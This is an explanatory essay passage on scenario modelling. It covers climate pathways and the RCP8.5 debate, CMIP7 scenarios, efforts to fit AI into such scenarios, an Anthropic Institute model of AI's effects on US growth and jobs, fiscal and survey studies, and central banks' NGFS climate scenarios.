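Five of the six models covered SSP3, and none of them could limit radiative forcing to 2.6 W/m² from that baseline. The baseline makes this difficult because the population grows quickly and relies increasingly on coal, while energy use per dollar and CO2 per unit of energy fall more slowly than they did between 1971 and 2010. The policy assumptions then delay action and leave most land-use emissions uncontrolled. Energy crops could replace some of the fossil fuel, but they compete with food for land and speed up deforestation.

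A simplified, invented calculation shows how much the delay can matter. Suppose rich and poor regions each emit 20 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and the target allows 1,000 billion tonnes in total from 2020 onwards. Once a region joins, it cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero over 40 years, emitting 400 billion tonnes in that time. If both start in 2020, the total is 800 billion tonnes, which meets the target. If the rich regions start in 2030 and the poor ones in 2040, they emit another 200 and 400 billion tonnes while they wait, and the total is 1,400 billion. Meeting the target would then require removing 400 billion tonnes from the atmosphere. Population, income and technology are the same in both cases.

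A real model may fail to reach a target because it runs out of ways to cut emissions, because it hits a limit on how fast new technology can spread, or because the carbon price rises so high that the equations no longer have a solution. Riahi and colleagues stress that such a failure doesn't prove the target impossible in the real world, and they read it as a sign of increased risk. A model may also find a solution that depends on policies no parliament would pass, so a solution doesn't prove that the target is achievable.

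Policymakers can still infer from the empty cell that a country planning for 2 degrees is relying on the world not becoming like SSP3, and that a plan that works only in SSP1 needs a fallback. The cell does not show which part of SSP3 keeps the models from reaching the target. To find out, a researcher could keep SSP3's population and economy but use SSP1's policy assumptions. If the models then reached the target, the obstacle would be late cooperation and weak rules on land, and diplomats could work on both. If they still failed, the obstacle would be things that change more slowly, such as population and technology.

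Failed runs can also make a policy look cheaper than it is. WITCH-GLOBIOM could not reach the 2.6 target from SSP5, though the other models could. A failed run produces no carbon price, so the published price range for SSP5 omits the model in which the target was hardest to reach.

### The field's own evaluation

O'Neill, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework*, judged that the pathways were largely meeting researchers' immediate needs. They counted more than 1,380 analyses that used the pathways. Over 890 of these used the population figures, over 780 used economic output and over 580 used the stories, but only about 60 used the education projections. More than 700 combined a pathway with a separate projection of greenhouse gas concentrations. O'Neill, Riahi and van Vuuren had helped to build the framework they were evaluating.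 The counts measure popularity among researchers and give little evidence of whether any government chose a better policy.

The criticisms are more informative, partly because the evaluators had no reason to exaggerate them. Policymakers and others outside research often found worlds without climate policy unrealistic, which made discussions with them harder. To estimate what a new law would add, people needed a baseline that included existing laws. The builders also describe the baseline inconsistently. Riahi and colleagues exclude only policies "beyond those in place today", whereas O'Neill and colleagues call the pathways "no-policy".

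Many studies had also used combinations that are unlikely according to the models, such as high forcing with a pathway other than SSP5, though some had good reasons, such as looking only at the near future. Research on policy remained uncoordinated, and hardly anyone had used shared assumptions about adaptation, because measures such as flood defences depend so much on local conditions. O'Neill and colleagues also thought the five worlds might allow too little for sudden change, including unexpectedly fast progress in AI.

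### Was the worst case business as usual?

The most common concentration projection in that count, used in 29 percent of the studies, was also the most extreme. Researchers published it in 2011 as RCP8.5, and its successor, built on SSP5, is called SSP5-8.5. In RCP8.5, yearly CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", meaning what would happen if nobody changed course.

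*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, explains how a deliberately extreme emissions scenario came to be treated as a forecast. Energy modellers had picked RCP8.5 from around the 90th percentile of the available baselines to represent the upper end. Other baselines, with much lower emissions, were just as plausible, but the climate scientists who used the scenario often didn't know this. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it, and in *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Their 2026 account is therefore a history of a dispute in which they took one side, although they treat the other side fairly.

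The defenders have a reasonable case for the scenario itself. Global emissions had risen by 30 percent in the decade before 2011, clean energy was expensive, and a century of growing fossil fuel use seemed plausible. Simulations of extreme warming also remain useful when emissions turn out lower, because the climate may react more strongly than expected. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026), a later analysis of the newest scenarios, put the chance of 4 degrees of warming under current policies at about 3 percent by 2100 and 25 percent by 2150. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know what 4 degrees would do. But this argument supports using the scenario as a stress test, not calling it "business as usual".

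How much avoided warming researchers credit to policy depends on the baseline they choose. Hausfather and colleagues use a preliminary scenario for current policies, with 2.8 degrees of warming in 2100. That is 1.7 degrees below RCP8.5 and 0.7 degrees below the average of the older baselines, which is about 3.5 degrees. They consider the smaller difference much easier to justify, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the progress. Even the 0.7 degrees is not due to climate policy alone, because solar power also became cheaper. American research funding, German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment contributed a lot to lowering its price, so the division between policy and technology is also uncertain.

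When RCP8.5's developers dropped the scenario in 2026, President Trump wrote that the projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The criticism was unfair because RCP8.5 was not a prediction, but people who had called it business as usual for years were in a weak position to say so.

### Policy moves into the scenarios

The replacements are seven scenarios for CMIP7, the next round of international climate modelling. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) define most of them by what governments do. The population and economic assumptions still come from updated versions of the old pathways. The temperatures below are Hausfather's central estimates from a simple climate model.

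| Scenario | Climate policy | Pathway | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back existing policy | SSP3 | 3.3 °C |
| High-to-Low | Little action until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP5 | 2.8 °C |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 stay as they are | SSP2 | 2.9 °C |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP2 | 2.3 °C |
| Low | Cuts that are likely to keep warming below 2 °C | SSP2 | 1.8 °C |
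| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts than in Very Low, then large-scale removal of CO2 | SSP2 | 1.7 °C |
| Very Low | Rapid cuts, with as little warming beyond 1.5 °C as is plausible | SSP1 | 1.6 °C |

The scenarios no longer include a baseline without climate policy. The Medium scenario partly replaces it as the reference point against which researchers can measure a new policy. Medium includes only measures that governments are implementing, so it leaves out the emission pledges for 2030. Comparisons with Medium can show what another law would add to the laws of 2025, which is a more practical question than the old baselines addressed, but they cannot show what those earlier laws achieved.

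Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios, and that nobody should treat Medium as the most likely future. They call the old extreme scenario implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, climate policy has emerged and emissions have grown more slowly. They give no probabilities, because calculating them requires judgements that the field does not share, but they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Readers will probably still treat Medium as a forecast, since it is in the middle and describes the present.

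A rollback of climate policy also doesn't explain all of the 0.4-degree difference in warming between High and Medium. High takes place in the fragmented world of SSP3 and Medium in SSP2, and two different integrated assessment models produced them. Some of the difference therefore comes from a larger population, slower technical progress and differences between the models. To measure the effect of the rollback, researchers have to run one model twice on the same pathway, changing only the policy, as the old design required despite its lack of realism.

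The uncertainty about the climate is larger than this difference. Hausfather gives a range of 2.6 to 4.4 degrees for the High scenario, and the World Climate Research Programme likewise notes in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4 degrees by 2100.

### Adding AI to the pathways

Researchers built the SSPs before anyone expected AI to matter much to the climate. In *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue that the pathways should account for AI. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute, where most of them work, AI could affect every driver in the pathways and might soon make today's scenarios obsolete. If AI raised economic growth, for example, it would change incomes, energy demand and the money available for sea walls all at once.

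Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025), started with digital technology in general, which the five stories barely mention. They measured it with a United Nations index that combines internet infrastructure, people's skills and online public services. In data from 62 countries for 2003 to 2020, they found that income per person, research spending and population size explained the index well. They used the pathways' projections of these factors to estimate the index up to 2050. In SSP3, 45 percent of people in these countries live in places with relatively little digital technology by 2050, compared with 5 percent in SSP5.

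In the calculation, richer countries get more digital technology, but the technology does not make them richer, because Fan and colleagues wanted to add to the pathways without changing their basic figures. For AI, that missing effect on wealth is what many people care about most. A statistical relationship from 2003 to 2020 also cannot capture the effect of later systems, and Fan and colleagues say that breakthroughs such as generative AI or AGI make their projections more uncertain.

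Other papers look directly at emissions. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a 2026 preprint, used an expert panel to identify how AI might raise or lower emissions and to estimate ranges for the effects up to 2040. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. If AI can either raise or lower emissions, a climate scenario needs assumptions about how people use AI as well as how capable it is.

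### Does AI have anything like emissions?

All of these projects add AI to climate scenarios. Borrowing the climate design for AI policy is harder, because the design depends on emissions in the middle of the chain. A tonne of CO2 from a coal plant in SSP3 warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car in SSP5, so climate modellers can add up tonnes from every country without knowing why people emitted them. Researchers could therefore combine the newer pathways with older projections of greenhouse gases. This approach works less well for air pollution and land use, whose effects depend on where they occur.

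Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, looks like the closest match because it has a unit and can be added up. But engineers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, is closer to what people want to know, but it cannot be added up. Two systems that can each do a four-hour task are not equivalent to one that can do an eight-hour task. Broader measures have the same problem as the digital index that Fan and colleagues chose, whose absolute values are hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues write that there is "no single consistent way" to quantify digital transformation.

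Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not predict outcomes the way emissions predict warming. The British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share a capability score but differ sharply in unemployment, as if two worlds had identical greenhouse gas emissions and only one warmed. A target also needs an agreed quantity. Researchers can use a model to find the cheapest way to reach 2.6 watts per square metre, but they could not do the same for a security score of 4 without first defining what that score means.

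This comparison makes climate research look slightly stronger than it is, because its projections are reliable only as far as temperature. The effects of warming on people depend again on the society. O'Neill and colleagues report that between 8 and 32 times as many people vulnerable to poverty are exposed to climate risks in SSP3 as in SSP1. Climate and AI scenarios are both weak on effects on society, though climate scenarios have a well-tested physical step before that point.

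AI researchers could still look for a meeting point for one policy at a time. For a retraining scheme, it might be the share of paid work that firms have actually handed over to AI. That share could reach 10 percent with very capable AI and cautious employers, or with mediocre AI and enthusiastic employers. An economist could start from the 10 percent without deciding which scenario was right, but would still have to work out how automated work translates into lost jobs. The same measure wouldn't help with a law against AI-designed pathogens, since one person with one AI system might be enough to pose the threat.

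## An economic model that turns AI capability into growth and jobs

Economists working with Anthropic have built a model that starts from nearly this quantity, the share of work in which firms use AI, and calculates growth, wages and unemployment from it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to the United States up to 2030. It presents three scenarios, without probabilities, to show what different beliefs about AI imply. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published the paper in September 2026.

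### Five paths and two frictions

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only these occupations. The rest work in jobs such as construction or cleaning. Five paths describe AI in each scenario, and two frictions slow workers who have to move between the groups. The table gives the values for 2030.

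| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, as a share of all work (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: how often people or firms use AI for those tasks (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time, in logarithms (a) | 0.30, or 35% | 0.45, or 57% | 0.80, or 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates the work instead of helping a worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
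| New tasks for people per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Friction: search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Friction: posting speed, per month (θ) | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The search discount describes how hard it is to change occupation. At 0.08, an unemployed office worker is 8 percent as likely to get a construction job as an unemployed construction worker. The posting speed is the share of unfilled positions that growing employers advertise each month. Oddly, it is highest in the extreme scenario, which makes unemployment there lower than it would be with the modest scenario's slow recruitment.

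### Who does the task

A task, such as reviewing contracts, consists of many instances, such as one contract. The production function combines all instances into the economy's output, Y:

Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is how much of instance i gets done and ωᵢ is its share of spending before AI. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which makes tasks poor substitutes for each other, and the formula simplifies to Y = 1 / Σ(ωᵢ² / yᵢ).

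Suppose an economy only designs and builds houses, and the two tasks have equal weight. With 0.5 units of each, output is 1. If AI doubles the amount of design, output rises to 1.33. If design becomes unlimited, output reaches only 2, because people still have to build the houses. The tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck, and the people who do them become more valuable.

Either people or capital, meaning machines and software, can do an instance:

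yᵢ = A × αL × ℓ + αK × k

In this equation ℓ is labour and k is capital, αL and αK are their productivity at this task, and A is the general stock of ideas, which makes all workers more productive. Firms choose whichever is cheaper, so if w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital, they use capital when r/αK is less than w/(A × αL). For example, a lawyer who costs 40 dollars an hour and reviews two contracts an hour costs 20 dollars per contract. An AI system that costs 30 dollars an hour and reviews three costs 10 dollars per contract, so the firm uses AI. If the AI system's cost rose above 60 dollars an hour, the firm would go back to the lawyer. However, the scenarios fix the share of automated work in advance, so the rule mainly serves to check that automation is still cheaper than labour when capital becomes more expensive.

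### From the automation share to lost jobs

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it is involved in 12 percent of all work. Labour earned 60 percent of income before AI. The rise in productivity is then approximately:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

That is about 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, mainly because higher returns attract investment, which raises the country's capital by 13.8 percent.

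The effect on jobs depends on how firms use AI. Three quarters of the use is automation, which removes 9 percent of people's work, and new tasks give a quarter of that back. The net loss is 6.75 percent. Workers who keep their tasks also need less time for them, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the extra demand for cheaper work absorbs only half of the time saved. This adds another 0.7 percent:

(1 − 0.25) × 0.75 × 0.12 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.074

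Employment outside cognitive work would have to grow by about 7.4 percent, because those occupations must meet the demands of a larger economy without help from AI. The cognitive group is bigger, so it would lose a smaller share of its jobs, about 4.5 percent.

If only half of AI use is automation and everything else stays the same, the productivity gain is still 3.2 percent, because its formula does not include the automation share. But the 0.074 falls to 0.059, and the loss of cognitive jobs falls from 4.5 to 3.5 percent. The British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy illustrate the same point without numbers. The figures above are approximations. The full simulation of the substantial scenario, which counts from mid-2026 and lets pay adjust, gives a loss of 3.9 percent.

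Losing a cognitive job leads to unemployment only if the next job takes time to find. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is a public version of the model. In its substantial scenario, 2.5 of every 100 American workers have to leave cognitive work by 2030. Of these, 1.8 have found work elsewhere by then and 0.7 are still looking.

### Three versions of 2030

| Result in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
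|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
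| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers receive 45 percent of income instead of about 60 percent. Workers as a whole therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues compare this scenario with forecasts of explosive growth and with stories such as AI 2027.

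The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The weak effects in labour statistics so far fit both a modest future and the early stage of an extreme one, so a government cannot use them to rule out either.

### Data for 2026, assumptions for 2030

Even this model lacks the validated parameters that Sarma and colleagues found missing. Its starting values come from data, but Korinek and colleagues chose the values for 2030, sometimes guided by past studies.

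The starting figure for affected tasks, 14 percent, comes from records of how people use Claude at work. It may be low, because the data are from late 2025 and give half weight to uses where Claude only assists. For diffusion, the economists started from a US Census Bureau finding that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They lowered this to 10 percent, by judgement, because firms use AI for only some of their work. The gains per task are based on field trials and on leading firms. Measured in logarithms, they are about a quarter of what an earlier Anthropic study estimated from conversations with Claude.

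The modest scenario's automation share is about half, which matches the share of chats on Claude's website that hand over the whole task. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, that share is about three quarters. The rate of new tasks comes from American history, in which new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and offset about half of it over the next thirty years. The normal search discount of 0.17 reflects official surveys in which one in seven people who found a job moved between the two groups. The two lower values are assumptions, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure how they fare.

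Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult ask 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI. Respondents estimated when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how much it would do without human help and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new occupation. The economists converted each person's answers into inputs for the model rather than asking for forecasts of GDP or unemployment. Among the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

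The agreement with the substantial scenario is weaker than it looks. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the economists translated into 71 percent of cognitive work, or 44 percent of all work. But the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 27 percent of the hours in their own job. The same conversion gives 17 percent of all work, which is below even the modest scenario. Respondents apparently expect AI to be better at other people's jobs than at their own, and the model's result depends on which of the two estimates one accepts.

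### Assumptions that carry the result

The elasticity of 0.5 is one of the model's most important assumptions. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the paper's robustness tests don't vary it. The effect of changing it can be calculated from the paper's equation for labour's share of income. In the extreme scenario, if investors supply unlimited capital at the usual return, workers keep 49 percent of income. With an elasticity of 1, they would keep 44 percent, because spending would no longer shift towards tasks that only people can do.

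The supply of capital matters even more for wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. With unlimited capital, it would be 30 percent higher. Nobody has measured how strongly the supply of capital responds to its rental price in an AI boom. They leaned towards a high value because investors worldwide finance computing equipment and firms can build it within a year or two. A shortage of electricity or chips would be a reason to choose a lower value.

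How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers face lower wages or unemployment. The baseline assumes that pay moves halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would find work. The table shows the extreme scenario under other assumptions.

| How pay adjusts | Cognitive wage | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
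| Half the gap in a year (baseline) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Half the gap in seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

The headline figure of nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed is therefore partly an assumption about how employers set pay.

Without rapid progress in robotics, electricians and builders remain scarce, so their wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario. With the capable robots of the British scenario Take-Off, those wages might not rise at all. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it lacks robots. The division into two groups is also crude. The public version suggests nursing as a new career for displaced programmers, but registered nurses belong to the cognitive group that AI shrinks.

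AI also does little to speed up research in the model. In the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because physical work still limits research and new ideas do not improve AI. To account for AI improving itself, the user has to enter a larger gain per task. According to Anthropic, several of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the model might underestimate this effect, and some questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

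The model omits financial crises, catastrophic risks and the demand created by building data centres. It also omits the further job losses that can follow when people who lose their jobs spend less, so it cannot reproduce Transformation Economy even with the same assumptions. In the model, a programmer who becomes a builder immediately earns a builder's full wage, which makes changing jobs look less costly than it usually is.

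### Where the chain stops

In their introduction, Korinek and colleagues name worker retraining, new forms of insurance and income support as possible responses, but they don't model any of these. The government in their model only collects a tax to pay for research.

They do calculate how much it would cost to compensate the losers. Without AI, cognitive workers would earn about 37 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario they lose 31 percent of that, which equals 11.6 percent of GDP without AI, or about 9 percent of the larger GDP with AI. The US spends roughly that share on Social Security and Medicare, its pension and health programmes for older people. Since GDP rises by 32 percent, the country could afford the transfer and still be more than 20 percent better off.

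The calculation assumes that neither the tax nor the payments would change anyone's behaviour, so GDP stays the same. But a tax on capital alone would have to take about a sixth of all capital income. Investors would then supply less capital, and in the model's results, scarce capital lowers wages. The transfer can also use up most of the gains. In one variant with moderate AI, heavy automation and scarce capital, GDP is 7.2 percent higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the increase. The economists call the question of which institutions could spread the gains "beyond our framework".

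A user could represent a retraining scheme by raising the search discount from 0.08 to the normal 0.17, on the assumption that courses make it easier to change occupation. But the user would first need to know how much a year of training raises the discount and what that training costs, and the paper provides neither figure.

Three months earlier, Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) had connected levels of disruption to policies, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. At about 5 percent, the government would give people investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and insure workers against a drop in pay. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits, expand retraining and regulate how quickly firms replace staff. The substantial scenario would fall into the 5 percent category and the extreme scenario into the 10 percent category.

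The two documents are mismatched in the extreme scenario if pay adjusts at once. Overall unemployment is then 3.1 percent, lower than normal, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. A government that watched only the unemployment rate would do nothing. Anthropic recommends also watching wages and labour's share of income, but doesn't say at what levels of either a policy should start.

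The framework also covers only the step from effect to policy. It relies on earlier studies for the outcome of each policy, and these often disagree. Wage insurance, for example, tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. American evidence suggests that it raises employment and pays for itself, but studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

### AI and the US public debt

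Some economists have traced AI's effects further, to the government's budget. The US Congressional Budget Office expects public debt to reach 175 percent of GDP by 2056. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) ask whether AI could prevent this. They simulate four cases up to 2036: an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one that improves health, and a combination of all three.

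A once-in-a-generation productivity boom could reduce the yearly US deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. Bove (2026) reports in *Fortune* that AI could cut 2.2 trillion dollars from the deficit by 2036. But other effects could cancel more than half of this benefit. If AI helps people live longer, the government pays more in pensions. Displaced workers need support, interest on the debt rises, and an AI arms race could increase military spending. Income also moves from wages to capital, which the US taxes less.

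Invented tax rates of 25 percent on labour and 15 percent on capital illustrate the loss from this last channel in the extreme scenario. Before AI, the government collects 21 percent of GDP. When labour's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, the government collects 19.5 percent. Revenue still rises by 23 percent because the economy is so much larger, but GDP rises by more.

Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate, an input to their fiscal model, affects the deficit far more than any other variable. Models like the Anthropic Institute's differ more on growth than on any other number. The fiscal model also works mainly through existing programmes and taxes, which respond automatically when people lose jobs or live longer, so its results show how today's rules would affect the budget, not which new law would be best.

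The Budget Lab at Yale University put productivity forecasts from a survey into a simple model, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). In the model, strong growth without mass unemployment stops the debt from rising as a share of the economy. If many people lose their jobs and the government helps those who cannot find work, the budget still improves, but by less. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the lab found in July that an AI boom would have limited fiscal benefit under current tax policy.

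Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine the government's choices in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In their most disruptive scenario, described in an interview with Harvard's Griffin Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, more workers lose their jobs permanently and all the additional income goes to the owners of capital. They assume this division of income, whereas the Anthropic Institute calculated nearly the same one in its extreme scenario.

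### What economists expect, and which policies they support

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast the effects of both AI and policies. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours.

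The respondents received three descriptions of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it completes almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

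If AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist expects GDP to grow by 3.3 percent a year up to 2030. That is slightly less than the average of about 3.7 percent in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, where AI affects only 30 percent of tasks, and far less than the average of about 8 percent in its extreme scenario. Slow adoption explains only part of the economists' lower forecast. They expect people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours if progress is rapid, not far below the 30 percent of work that AI does in the extreme scenario. They must also expect a smaller gain from each use, although their figure counts an hour in which AI helps a little the same as an hour in which it does everything.

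Karger and colleagues then broke down the spread in the growth forecasts for 2030. Individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario accounted for 79 percent, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI for 16 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress for only 0.3 percent. This supports the view that the link from capability to society is the weak one, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about the technology. The evidence against his view is weakened because each scenario combined progress in software with progress in robotics instead of describing a single level of capability, so two economists who chose "rapid" may have pictured different capabilities.

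The respondents also estimated the separate effects of six policies. The researchers told them to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy, which avoids mistaking a conditional forecast for the policy's effect. Four of the policies concern workers directly. The table shows the economists' median estimates for labour-force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work.

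| Policy | Change in participation by 2030, in percentage points | Support among economists | Support among the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.5, or +1 with rapid progress | 72% | 79% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 0 | 62% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | −2 | 37% | 48% |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | +1 to +2 | 14% | 57% |

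Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect labor force participation to fall from 62.6 to 59.1 percent by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Retraining that raised participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people according to a summary of the survey, would make up for less than a third of that decline. Some of the economists doubted that people could retrain as quickly as AI advances.

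The economists' support for policies does not match their forecasts of what those policies would do. They expect a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but it is the one they support least. Most favour better unemployment benefits, which they expect to change neither participation nor growth, and some said this was because such benefits stabilise society. The survey did not include forecasts of how each policy would affect the incomes of people who lose their jobs, although protecting those incomes is the main purpose of unemployment insurance.

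Karger and colleagues asked respondents about the effects of each policy twice, once for the future they expected and once for rapid progress. They asked about support only once, without specifying a scenario. The results therefore don't distinguish an economist who opposes a basic income because rapid progress seems unlikely from one who would oppose it in any future. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if progress were rapid, but the survey did not measure how many economists would then support it.

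## Central banks' climate scenarios and a withdrawn damage estimate

If the Anthropic Institute's economic model contained a faulty number, everyone who used its results would repeat the error. Central banks have had this problem with climate scenarios. Many of them use the same set, published by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors founded in 2017. In November 2024 the NGFS roughly tripled its estimate of what warming would cost the world economy by 2050 under existing climate policies. Most of the increase came from one study, which *Nature* retracted thirteen months later.

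### Scenarios that start from policy

Phase V, the fifth release of the NGFS scenarios (NGFS, 2024), contains seven scenarios in four groups. The groups differ in how strong climate policy is, how early it starts and how well countries coordinate it.

| Group | Scenarios | Climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Net Zero 2050, Below 2 °C, Low Demand | Starts early and gradually becomes stricter |
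| Disorderly | Delayed Transition | Emissions do not fall until 2030, then governments act forcefully |
| Hot house world | Current Policies, NDCs | Governments keep today's policies, or also meet their pledges for 2030 |
| Too little, too late | Fragmented World | Late and uncoordinated |

Supervisors want to know about physical risk, which is the loss from warming, and transition risk, which is the loss from moving away from fossil fuels. Both risks are low in the orderly scenarios and high in Fragmented World. The NGFS states that none of the scenarios is a forecast.

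### From a carbon price to a bank's losses

The chain begins with three integrated assessment models, the type climate researchers use with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The modellers take population and economic growth from the middle pathway, SSP2, and calculate the carbon price that each policy requires. This is a shadow price, meaning the cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions. According to an NGFS overview (2024), reaching net zero by 2050 requires a carbon price of about 300 dollars per tonne by 2035. The price was 50 dollars lower in the previous release because governments had delayed less. At such prices, fossil fuels provide around 20 percent of the world's energy in 2050, compared with 67 percent under Current Policies.

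Economists then enter the energy use and the revenue from carbon taxes into NiGEM, a model of the world economy. In NiGEM, a smaller energy supply reduces what firms can produce, and carbon taxes raise consumer prices. The results include GDP and inflation.

Two assumptions at this step make early action look better. In Net Zero 2050 and Below 2 °C, governments invest half of the carbon revenue and use the other half to reduce debt, while in the other scenarios they use it to cut taxes. The modellers also add a temporary loss of business confidence in 2031 to the disorderly scenarios only. Both choices are defensible, but a finance minister who compares Net Zero 2050 with Delayed Transition is comparing two budget policies as well as two starting dates.

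The last step belongs to the banks and their supervisors, who translate GDP and other results into unpaid loans. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank has lent 10 billion euros to companies. In a normal year 2 percent of the loans default, and the bank loses 40 percent of the money in each:

10 billion × 0.02 × 0.40 = 80 million euros

Suppose also that each percent of lost GDP adds 0.1 percentage points to the default rate. If warming lowers GDP by 5 percent, the default rate rises to 2.5 percent and the bank loses 100 million euros. If warming lowers GDP by 15 percent, the bank loses 140 million. The loss due to warming triples, from 20 to 60 million euros, even though the bank has made the same loans. The 5 and 15 percent figures are the network's rounded estimates for 2050 under Current Policies, before and after it adopted the new study.

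### The equation that turns warming into lost output

Economists call such an equation a damage function. For each country, Phase V uses:

D = α × T + β × T²

D is the change in GDP in percent, T is the rise in global temperature since 2020, and α and β measure how sensitive the country's GDP is to warming. With invented values of −6 for α and −2 for β, half a degree of warming lowers GDP by 3.5 percent, one degree by 8 percent and one and a half degrees by 13.5 percent, so each additional half degree lowers GDP by more than the one before.

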